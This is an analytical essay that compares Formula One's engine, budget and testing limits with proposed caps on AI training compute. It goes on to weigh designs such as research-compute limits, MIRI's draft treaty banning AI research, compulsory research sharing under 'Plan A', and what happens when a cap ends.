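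The teams had very unequal resources when the spending limit began. According to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright (2023), Mercedes spent about $484 million in 2019 and won the championship, while Williams spent $141 million and came last. Race results are public. Timing equipment records every lap to the thousandth of a second, and points from each race decide the annual drivers' and teams' titles.

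### Frozen and rationed engines

From 2007 the FIA froze the design of the 2.4-litre V8 engines that all teams used. Manufacturers could still change parts to make them cheaper or more reliable, and some of those changes seem to have added power too. By the end of 2008 Renault's engine had fallen behind, and the FIA let Renault improve it for 2009 to restore parity.

The freeze made the engines nearly equal, but it did not keep the same teams on top. Ferrari won the team title in 2007 and 2008. In 2009 the FIA rewrote the aerodynamic rules, and Brawn won with Mercedes engines, a year after the same team had finished ninth under the name Honda. Red Bull then won four titles in a row with Renault engines. Since no team could gain much from the engine, teams worked on the airflow over and under the car. Red Bull also changed the electronic settings of its frozen engine so that exhaust gas kept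 flowing under the car when the driver lifted off the accelerator, which pressed the car onto the road in corners. Rivals copied the idea, and the FIA restricted it for 2012.

In 2014 the FIA replaced the V8s with smaller turbocharged engines that also recover energy from braking and from the exhaust. The new rules allowed each engine at most 100 kilograms of fuel an hour, which releases about 1,200 kilowatts. Then

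power = efficiency × 1,200 kilowatts.

At the fuel limit, an engine that turns 30% of the fuel's energy into motion, roughly what the V8s managed, produces 360 kilowatts. One that turns 50% into motion produces 600, and Mercedes said in 2017 that its engine had passed 50% on the test bench. Power is efficiency times the energy the fuel limit allows, just as effective compute is algorithmic efficiency times the compute cap (E = A × C).

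The FIA also limited changes to engine design. It assigned each part of the engine a number of "tokens", 66 in all, and let each manufacturer use 32 of them on changes for 2015. Mercedes had by far the best engine when the rules began, and it won 51 of the 59 races from 2014 to 2016. Honda, which joined in 2015 with a slow and unreliable engine, had too few tokens to redesign it quickly. The FIA dropped the system for 2017. Mercedes' share of wins fell over the next four seasons, to 51 of 79 races, but it still won every team title. Honda won its first race of the period in 2019, and Max Verstappen won the 2021 drivers' title with a Honda engine in his Red Bull.

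Mercedes won eight team titles in a row from 2014 to 2021 (Harrington, 2026, *How soon can Mercedes win the 2026 F1 constructors' championship?*). Tokens probably prolonged its advantage, because they limited the manufacturers with the most to fix. The size of that effect is unclear because the 2017 rules also brought wider cars and tyres, and by then the other manufacturers had had three years to learn about the new engines.

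The FIA froze engines again from 2022 to 2025, and this time Renault stayed behind. By 2023 its engine was the weakest. The FIA and the teams discussed letting Renault catch up, but no change followed. Alpine, Renault's team and the only one to use its engine, finished fourth in 2022 and last in 2025. Renault then stopped making Formula One engines. Alpine switched to Mercedes engines for 2026 and was sixth with one race to go. The parity adjustment of 2009 had closed Renault's engine deficit under the first freeze, but its deficit under the second freeze remained.

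### Capped budgets

The FIA's *2021 Formula 1 Financial Regulations* (2021) limited each team's spending to $145 million in 2021 and $140 million in 2022 for a 21-race season, plus $1.2 million for each extra race. From 2023 the base figure was $135 million, adjusted for inflation, according to Motor Sport's *What is Formula 1's cost cap?* The cap leaves out drivers' salaries and engine costs, as Firstpost reported when the FIA approved it, so it is not directly comparable with Mercedes' $484 million. Still, the 2021 limit was about what Williams had spent in total two years earlier, so the cap restrained the richest teams but hardly affected the poorest.

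Red Bull overspent in the first year. Kieran Jackson of the Independent put the excess at £1.864 million, or £432,652 if Red Bull had correctly applied a tax credit. Sports Illustrated (2022) gives the smaller figure as 0.37% of the cap, which makes the larger one about 1.6%. The FIA corrected the accounts in 13 areas, including catering, sick pay and the value of unused parts, and said it had no evidence of bad faith. Red Bull accepted a $7 million fine and a 10% cut in aerodynamic testing for 12 months in an agreement dated 26 October 2022 (reprinted in Autosport's *Full FIA report on Red Bull F1 cost cap breach and penalty*, 2022). By settling, Red Bull avoided a points deduction, as Motor Sport explains, and Verstappen kept his title.

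Verstappen had beaten Lewis Hamilton of Mercedes to the championship by eight points, in the last race of the season. Hamilton claimed that another $300,000 of upgrades would have won it for him, according to *F1 cost cap*, an explainer by Crash.net. That is the losing driver's estimate, and nobody can check it. But when two cars are so evenly matched, an advantage worth less than 1% of the budget could plausibly decide the result.

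The cap also makes mistakes harder to repair, because a team that starts the season with a bad car can't simply spend more to fix it. According to *F1's cost cap makes fightbacks more "painful", says FIA*, the FIA believes the cap may have brought teams closer together, because big spenders could no longer buy extra performance.

### More testing for slower teams

Since 2021 the FIA has also limited wind tunnel time and computer simulations of airflow, with larger allowances for teams lower in the standings. From 2022 to 2025 the champion got 70% of a standard allowance, and the share rose by five percentage points per place to 115% for the team in tenth. The previous year's standings determined the shares for the first half of the year, and the current standings determined them for the second.

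The table follows the first and last teams of each season into the next, when they started with the least and the most testing.

| Season | Champion team | Its place a year later | Last team | Its place a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Mercedes | 3rd | Haas | 8th |
| 2022 | Red Bull | 1st | Williams | 7th |
| 2023 | Red Bull | 3rd | Haas | 7th |
| 2024 | McLaren | 1st | Sauber | 9th |
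| 2025 | McLaren | Level on points for 3rd, one race left | Alpine | 6th, one race left |

Under the cap, all five last-place teams improved the following year, though none climbed higher than sixth. Before the cap, Williams had finished last three years running, from 2018 to 2020. Part of the improvement is unavoidable, because a last-place team can't fall any further.

McLaren is the strongest case for the idea that limits help followers. It finished fifth in 2022, so it started 2023 with 90% of the standard testing allowance. Red Bull, as champion, had 70%, which its penalty reduced to 63%, so McLaren could do about 1.4 times as much testing as Red Bull. McLaren scored 17 points in the first eight races of 2023 and 285 in the remaining 14, then won the team title in 2024 and 2025. The freeze kept its Mercedes engines the same, so the improvement came from the rest of the car.

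But Red Bull won 21 of the 22 races in 2023 with the smallest testing allowance in the sport. Any effect of the testing rule probably took a year or more to appear, since teams do much of the work on a car before its season starts. Other things changed too. McLaren reorganised its technical staff in early 2023, began using its own new wind tunnel that summer, and hired Rob Marshall, a senior Red Bull designer, who started in January 2024. The wind tunnel and Marshall came too late to explain McLaren's first big improvement, in July 2023. Adrian Newey, who designed many of Red Bull's winning cars, announced in May 2024 that he was leaving.

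Newey's next team, Aston Martin, is a reason not to read too much into such moves. It recruited him and aerodynamicists from other teams, and built a wind tunnel that a Spanish commentator called the best, as quoted in Nextgen-Auto's *FIA expands engine catch-up rules amid Honda crisis* (2026). With one race of 2026 left, the team had seven points and was tenth of eleven. Its Honda engine was more than 4% less powerful than the best engine by the FIA's measure.

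Before the cap began, Autosport's *The unavoidable consequence of F1's budget cap* argued that its timing could lock in the competitive order for years. The order at the very front has changed, with Mercedes, Red Bull and McLaren all winning team titles since 2021. The prediction looks better for the top four as a group. Mercedes, Red Bull, Ferrari and McLaren filled the first four places in every season from 2021 to 2026 except 2022, when Alpine beat McLaren to fourth. After 22 races of 2026, McLaren had 456 points in fourth and Racing Bulls had 116 in fifth.

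### What studies of competitive balance can separate

The FIA introduced the spending cap, the sliding scale for testing, a new generation of cars and an engine freeze within about a year of one another. In a master's thesis, *The Impact of Financial Regulations on Competitive Balance*, Foghsgaard and Nymand (2024) tried to isolate the cap's effect using data on every race from 1998 to 2023. They found no evidence that the cap had improved balance within races, within seasons or between seasons, but warn that the 2022 technical rules obscure its effect. Their data also end with Red Bull's most dominant season, before McLaren won its first title under the cap, so a delayed effect would not show up.

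Petróczy and Csató (2026), in *Ranking-based competitive balance measures in Formula One*, compared the starting and finishing orders of all 1,125 races from 1950 to 2024. For each race, they divided the number of pairs of drivers whose order had reversed by the number of possible pairs, which is 190 for a field of 20. By this measure, races in the last two decades were less competitive than ever before. That period includes both engine freezes, the token system and the start of the cost cap.

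This is weak evidence of whether the teams were equal, because two identical cars that start first and second and finish in the same order count as no change. Cars have also become far more reliable. When many cars broke down, retirements shuffled the order, and Petróczy and Csató think the falling rate of technical failures helps explain a shift around 1992.

Petróczy and Csató also searched for years in which the trend changed abruptly, and found 1965, 1981 and 1992. Their main test requires each period to contain at least 15% of the seasons, or about 11 years, so it couldn't have detected a change in 2021. A variant with shorter periods found no change after 1990, though the data included only four seasons of the cap. An earlier study that they review linked a fall in competitiveness between the mid-2000s and early 2010s to rule changes such as the engine restrictions, but Petróczy and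 Csató found no break in those years on a similar measure.

Other research suggests that rule changes matter in their own right. Mastromarco and Runkel (2004) found that rule changes between 1950 and 2003 made teams perform worse but brought them closer together. In a later version of the study, they reported that the FIA usually changes the rules after an unbalanced season, when the gaps might have shrunk anyway. Lee and colleagues, whose work Petróczy and Csató also review, found that lap times were less spread out in 2022 than in 2021. But 2022 was both the first year of new cars and the second year of the cap, so their comparison can't separate the two effects.

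### Extra upgrades for slow engines in 2026

The 2026 rules brought new cars and new engines, with nearly half the power now coming from electric motors. The FIA again restricts changes to the engine, but this time a scheme called Additional Development and Upgrade Opportunities (ADUO) gives manufacturers that fall behind some extra chances to improve, while leaving the leader's engine as it is. According to *What is ADUO?* (2026), the aim is to avoid another 2014, when a large gap at the start of a rules cycle lasted for years.

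Three times a season, the FIA measures how far each combustion engine, without its electric motor, trails the best one. *ADUO tweaks give struggling Honda a chance to spend more on F1* and *FIA expands ADUO safety net as cancelled races force Formula 1 rule* report the allowances that the FIA settled on in May 2026.

| Gap to the best engine | Extra upgrades, this season and next | Extra spending | Extra hours on the test bench |
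|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2% | None | None | None |
| 2–4% | One each | $3.0 million | 70 |
| 4–6% | Two each | $4.65 million | 110 |
| 6–8% | Two each | $6.35 million | 150 |
| 8–10% | Two each | $8.0 million | 190 |
| Over 10% | Two each | $11.0 million, plus $8.0 million in 2026 only | 230 |

According to the FIA's *Power Ups*, a manufacturer can receive the extra upgrades only once a season, even if it is still behind at the next review.

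In the first review, after five races, the FIA judged that Red Bull had the best combustion engine and that Mercedes trailed it by 2% to 4%. Mercedes therefore earned an extra upgrade, although Sky Sports reported that it had won six of the first seven races. Ferrari, Audi and Honda were more than 4% behind and got two upgrades each. Red Bull disputed the finding. It in effect faced an engine freeze while its rivals could improve, according to *FIA reveals latest ADUO results in final review of 2026 F1 season* (Cobb, 2026). The two later reviews did not change the results.

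Lap times suggest that ranking was a poor guide to the speed of the whole car. By mid-June Red Bull was on average 0.65 seconds a lap slower than Mercedes in qualifying, according to The Race's *The figures that show how ludicrous Red Bull benchmark status is*. McLaren, which uses the same engine as Mercedes, was 0.40 seconds behind Mercedes, and Ferrari, which uses a different engine, was 0.41 seconds behind.

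With one race left, *New F1 championship standings after the Qatar Grand Prix* (2026) lists Mercedes on 709 points, Ferrari on 531, and Red Bull and McLaren on 456 each. Mercedes has won 13 of the 22 races. *F1* (2026), from Motorsport.com's Brazilian edition, gives each team's points race by race. Grouping the races by the FIA's review periods gives each team's share of the top four teams' combined points in each period.

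| Races | Mercedes | Ferrari | McLaren | Red Bull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 41% | 28% | 20% | 11% |
| 6–11 | 29% | 29% | 21% | 22% |
| 12–18 | 32% | 24% | 19% | 25% |
| 19–22 | 28% | 16% | 28% | 28% |

Mercedes lost most of its early advantage within five months of the season's start, but the extra engine upgrades explain little of this. Red Bull received none and improved the most, while Ferrari received two and ended with a smaller share than it started with. In *Cuándo se decidió realmente el mundial de F1 2026 para Mercedes*, Ehlen (2026) attributes the catch-up to teams learning how their new cars behave and fixing the cars' weaknesses. He adds that the engine alone can't have given Mercedes its early lead, because McLaren had the same one.

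The upgrades may take longer to affect results. Mattia Binotto, who runs Audi's team, said at the Japanese Grand Prix that engine development takes a long time and that Audi was aiming to compete for titles in 2030. The last row of the table also covers only four races, and a team can lose 25 points through a single retirement.

### Which limits on AI these rules resemble

An engine freeze is much stricter than a per-run cap because it stops improvement. Unlike a per-run cap, the cost cap limits research spending.

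| Formula One rule | What it limits | Nearest limit on AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel flow, from 2014 | Energy that goes into the engine | A per-run cap |
| Engine freeze, 2007–2013 and 2022–2025 | Changes to the design | A ban on adopting new training methods |
| Tokens, 2014–2016 | How much of the design may change | A quota of changes to training methods |
| Cost cap, from 2021 | Annual development spending | A limit on research budgets, including staff and experiments |
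| Testing scale, from 2021 | Experiments, with less for leaders | A limit on experiment compute that varies with rank |
| ADUO, from 2026 | Improvements, with exceptions for laggards | A ban on new methods, with exceptions for followers |

The closest match to a per-run cap is therefore the period from 2017 to 2020, when the FIA limited fuel but not development spending or engine changes. Mercedes won every team title in those four years, although by smaller margins than before. This fits the view that a leader with a large budget can stay ahead when everyone has the same input. Money doesn't fully explain the result, because Ferrari also spent heavily and won none of those titles.

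The years after 2021, when the lead changed more often, are weaker evidence about the effects of a per-run cap because the FIA was then limiting spending and testing as well as fuel. If the spending and testing limits caused the closer competition, it isn't evidence that a cap on training runs alone would help followers.

Rivals can also see one another's cars. Photographers record every new wing, and competitors can test a copy in a wind tunnel within weeks. The inside of an engine is harder to see, which may be one reason Mercedes' engine advantage lasted so long. A lab's training methods are also hard to see unless it publishes them. But Formula One manufacturers have to supply customer teams with engines of the same specification as their own, and McLaren won two titles with an engine bought from a competitor. No rule requires an AI lab to sell access to its best model.

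Formula One resets points to zero every year, and new technical rules in 2009, 2014, 2022 and 2026 made part of each team's knowledge obsolete. These rule changes helped Brawn in 2009 and Mercedes in 2014 and 2026, so they can create a dominant team as well as end another's dominance. AI research has no scheduled resets, and methods a lab develops one year usually remain useful the next.

Engine efficiency has a much closer limit than AI training efficiency seems to have. If a manufacturer's engine turns 40% of its fuel's energy into motion, even a perfect rival engine would be only 2.5 times as efficient. Estimates of the remaining room for improvement in AI training run to many factors of ten. Unlike a faster car, an AI model can also help design its successor.

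Finally, a single organisation, the FIA, writes the rules, inspects the cars, audits the accounts and imposes the penalties. The eleven teams cooperate with it and need its permission to race. Even so, the FIA took until October 2022 to settle a dispute over spending in 2021, and in 2026 the manufacturer it ranked first disputed the measurement. AI labs answer to several governments, some of them rivals, and no common inspector can enter their data centres.

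## How the design of a cap changes who benefits

A per-run cap stops the leader from training larger models than the follower, but it does not limit the leader's experiments, staff, private data or research agents. Other rules would limit some of these. Formula One has limited spending and testing as well as fuel, and governments could similarly combine limits on AI development.

| Design | Experiments | Staff | Private data | Research agents |
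|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-run cap | No limit on number | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Limit on research compute | Fewer | No effect | Less data from models | Fewer |
| Limit on chips owned | Fewer | No effect | Less data from models | Fewer |
| Cap that falls with efficiency | Smaller, but cheaper to repeat | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Ban on algorithmic research | Mostly illegal | Must change jobs or topics | Depends on the rule | Illegal, but hard to detect |
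| Compulsory sharing | Rivals see the results | Rivals see the findings | Depends on the rule | Rivals see the findings |

### Limits on experiments and chips

The effect of a per-run cap depends on what counts as a run. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, includes large-scale searches for the best training settings in its definition. If a lab trained fifty variants of a model at 10²⁴ FLOP each to find the best one, inspectors could count them as one run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, fifty times the draft's limit. Under a narrower definition, the leader in the earlier example could do all 1,260 cap-sized runs a year that its 100,000 research chips can handle.

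A limit on total research compute would avoid that dispute, and a fixed limit in FLOP a year would also narrow the lead. The example leader can do about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP a year, and the follower, with 2,000 chips, about 2.5 × 10²⁵. An annual limit of 10²⁶ would cut the leader's advantage in research compute from 50-fold to fourfold. If chips have a third of the weight in research and r is 1, the leader's long-run efficiency lead from chips would fall from 3.7-fold to 1.6-fold.

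But the follower might not catch up any sooner. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, efficiency improves more slowly when experiment compute stops growing. If the yearly gain fell from threefold to 1.57-fold, the smaller lead would last about a year, as the larger one did before.

The limit could instead be a share of each lab's compute. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, give the example of 80% for serving customers and 20% for research. Such a rule could widen the leader's relative advantage in research compute. Suppose the leader uses half of its 200,000 chips for research, while the follower has few customers and uses all 2,000 of its chips for research. Under the rule, the leader would keep 40,000 research chips and the follower 400, so the ratio would double from 50 to 100.

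A limit on the number of chips a lab owns would reduce its experiments, agents and production of synthetic data together. MIRI's draft treaty doesn't set one for individual labs. It requires any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s to be kept in a monitored facility, but the owner keeps them. It also lets the treaty's governing council limit the world's annual production of AI chips, leaving room to replace old chips and expand modestly. Unless the council reserved new chips for smaller labs, a production limit would tend to preserve each lab's present share of chips.

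### A cap that falls over time

If governments lowered the cap as training became more efficient, as *The Closing Window* argues they must, the effect on the lead would depend on whose efficiency they tracked. Suppose the leader's efficiency triples every year, the follower's doubles, and governments cut the cap to a third of its previous level each year to match the leader. The leader's effective compute stays constant, while the follower's falls by a third every year. If governments tracked published methods instead, a leader that improved faster in private would keep gaining.

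One clear benefit of a falling cap for the follower is that full-size runs take less compute. If the cap fell threefold a year, it would drop from 10²⁵ to 10²⁴ FLOP in about two years. The example follower could then do 25 full-size runs a year on the same chips, up from 2.5.

But a cap can't fall forever. MIRI's draft requires no approval for runs below 10²² FLOP, which 16 H100s can finish in about a week. A cap that started at 10²⁴ and fell threefold a year would reach that level in a little over four years. If it fell at Scher's 60-fold annual rate for catch-up progress, it would get there in just over one year. Inspectors would then have to find much smaller groups of chips, and anyone with about $500,000 to spend on hardware could train a model at the cap. Barnett, who wrote *The Closing Window*, thinks limits on compute would probably become unworkable if a single consumer chip were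 enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

### MIRI's ban on research

This is why MIRI wants to restrict research as well as compute. Its draft agreement, which the United States and China would lead, bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP may use only methods on an approved list, and they need approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, who check the code and training data. The draft also prohibits or closely controls research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and research on more efficient AI chips. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, stays legal.

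MIRI calls restricting research "normally a bad idea" but considers it necessary here. It assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, which would steadily weaken a fixed cap. A single invention can also bring several years' worth of progress with little warning. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress. Finally, an approach other than deep learning might need so little compute that no practical cap would stop it.

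A successful ban would stop the leader from using its staff and chips to extend its efficiency lead, but it would also stop the follower from closing the gap. The draft forbids publishing, teaching or funding prohibited research, which would block most of the routes by which new methods reach followers. The one route it leaves open is the approved list. A lab that wants to use a private method in a larger run must reveal it to inspectors, and rivals could learn from the list if it were public.

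The draft also protects incumbents by letting companies keep running models they trained before the agreement, so OpenAI could continue to sell GPT-5. By Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-5's training compute, a new competitor training at 10²⁴ FLOP would need methods 66 times as efficient to match it, and could not legally do the research to find them. Followers would still have room for distillation, because the draft permits up to 10²³ FLOP of further training on each existing model above 10²⁴ FLOP. MIRI counted between 50 and 100 such models by mid-2025, many of them downloadable.

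MIRI lists giving up the US technological lead among the drawbacks of its plan. That is fair for the race towards superintelligence, which would stop, but less accurate for products, because the companies that had already trained the largest models would keep an advantage that nobody could legally match.

Enforcement also affects the leading labs' advantage. MIRI proposes interviews with researchers, checks on where they work, and auditors inside high-risk organisations. It considers this feasible because the top AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff. AI agents don't have employment records, and telling prohibited research from permitted use would require monitoring what models do. Barnett accepts that restrictions on human researchers would be far less effective once AI systems could automate the work. If a ban stopped human researchers but not AI agents, it would favour the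 lab that could run the most agents.

### Plan A and compulsory sharing

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* takes almost the opposite approach. Its "Plan A" is a recommendation written as a scenario in which the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on it in July.

In *Executive summary*, the blogger hardlyworking1 describes a sequence in which countries declare their computing infrastructure and the whole world pauses training of new models. After long negotiations, training resumes under "Total Research Transparency", which requires frontier companies to publish their algorithms and give others access to their models. According to *total research transparency would be nice*, everyone could see anything that one AI researcher can see, such as training code or model designs.

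Plan A lets training runs keep growing. Forethought reports that runs in the scenario go from 10²⁶ FLOP now to 10³² in 2035, while governments try to slow algorithmic progress. That growth is about 4.6-fold a year, close to the historical rate.

The plan would therefore remove the leaders' advantage in algorithms, which a per-run cap leaves in place, but keep their advantage in compute, which a cap removes. If all research reaches every lab, the growth model used earlier gives a long-run efficiency ratio of one, however unequal the labs' research budgets are. Buteau writes in *ai 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* that Plan A lets many companies and countries catch up to near the frontier. But a run of 10³² FLOP would occupy about 29 billion H100-speed chips for 100 days at 40% utilisation. Chips will improve by 2035, but a follower could still know how to train such a model and be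 unable to pay for it.

A lab that had to share its algorithms but not its training environments would keep part of its lead, although rivals with access to its models could close some of the gap through distillation. Compulsory sharing also weakens the incentive to look for new methods, because a lab that pays for a discovery gains little over its rivals. The weaker incentive helps a government that wants slower progress.

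If Forethought's argument about scale-dependent methods is right and a hard cap holds capabilities back for longer than MIRI assumed, the case for banning research is weaker. A per-run cap alone might then be enough for longer, leaving labs free to compete on methods.

Plan A has the opposite problem, because the same argument implies that slowing research is harder while training runs are growing. If a method's advantage grew with scale as the transformer's did over the LSTM, that advantage would be about 48 times larger at 10³² FLOP than at 10²⁶. Regulators would struggle to keep labs from discovering such a method, and a lab that hid one would gain far more than it would under a fixed cap. Plan A therefore depends heavily on whether the sharing rule works.

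### When a cap ends

Critics of compute caps warn of an "overhang", a stock of unused capacity that labs could exploit quickly once a cap ended. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that a cap leads to rapid progress later only if labs evade it or governments lift it suddenly, and if labs can then catch up to where they would have been without it. If progress only resumes at its old rate, the cap has delayed it.

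Ending a cap suddenly would favour the lab with the most chips. Suppose a government lifts a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP overnight. In 100 days, the example leader could do a run of 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 35 times the old cap, while the follower could do one of 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which the cap already allowed. If the leader is three times as efficient, its advantage in effective compute for a 100-day run jumps from about fourfold to 150-fold. If its fleet had grown fourfold a year during a three-year cap, its first run could be 64 times larger still.

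Methods found under the cap would add to this advantage if they also worked at larger sizes, but some wouldn't. Labs would also have had little practice with bigger runs. AI Impacts notes that a lab would do better at a 10²⁸ FLOP run if it had done a 10²⁷ FLOP run a year earlier. The leader's first large model might therefore perform much worse than its effective compute suggests. But the leader could also do more of the intermediate runs needed to gain that practice.

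A cap can reduce the best labs' lead while it lasts, as AI Impacts also warns. A temporary cap could therefore help followers for a few years, but the leaders could regain their advantage once it ended, especially if labs kept buying chips in the meantime. Governments could avoid part of this by raising the cap gradually. MIRI's optional limit on chip production addresses the same problem, since it is meant to keep any country from building up enough capacity for a sudden breakout.

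Who benefits also depends on how a cap ends. AI Impacts lists several ways a cap might end abruptly, including an expiry date, a court ruling, and a government's alarm at a rival's progress. MIRI would keep its restrictions until researchers had a record of solving alignment problems over many years, and suggests that a globally monitored project might then develop advanced AI. If that project were the only one allowed, no private lab would benefit from the overhang.

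### Proposals and measures in 2026

None of these designs appears to be in force. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, but it had no legal effect. MIRI acknowledged at the time that the political will for its agreement did not exist, and proposed building up to the agreement through transparency and confidence-building measures. Plan A puts the chance of something like it happening at 5% to 20%, according to Rodriguez and Cox.

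Calls in 2026 to slow down are not caps either. According to Axios, the AI Futures Project believes people can't prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready. *The Closing Window* recommends steps governments could take now, including locating existing AI chips, building location tracking into new ones and requiring developers to report what their models can do. These steps would make a future cap easier to enforce, but they wouldn't limit the compute used in any training run.
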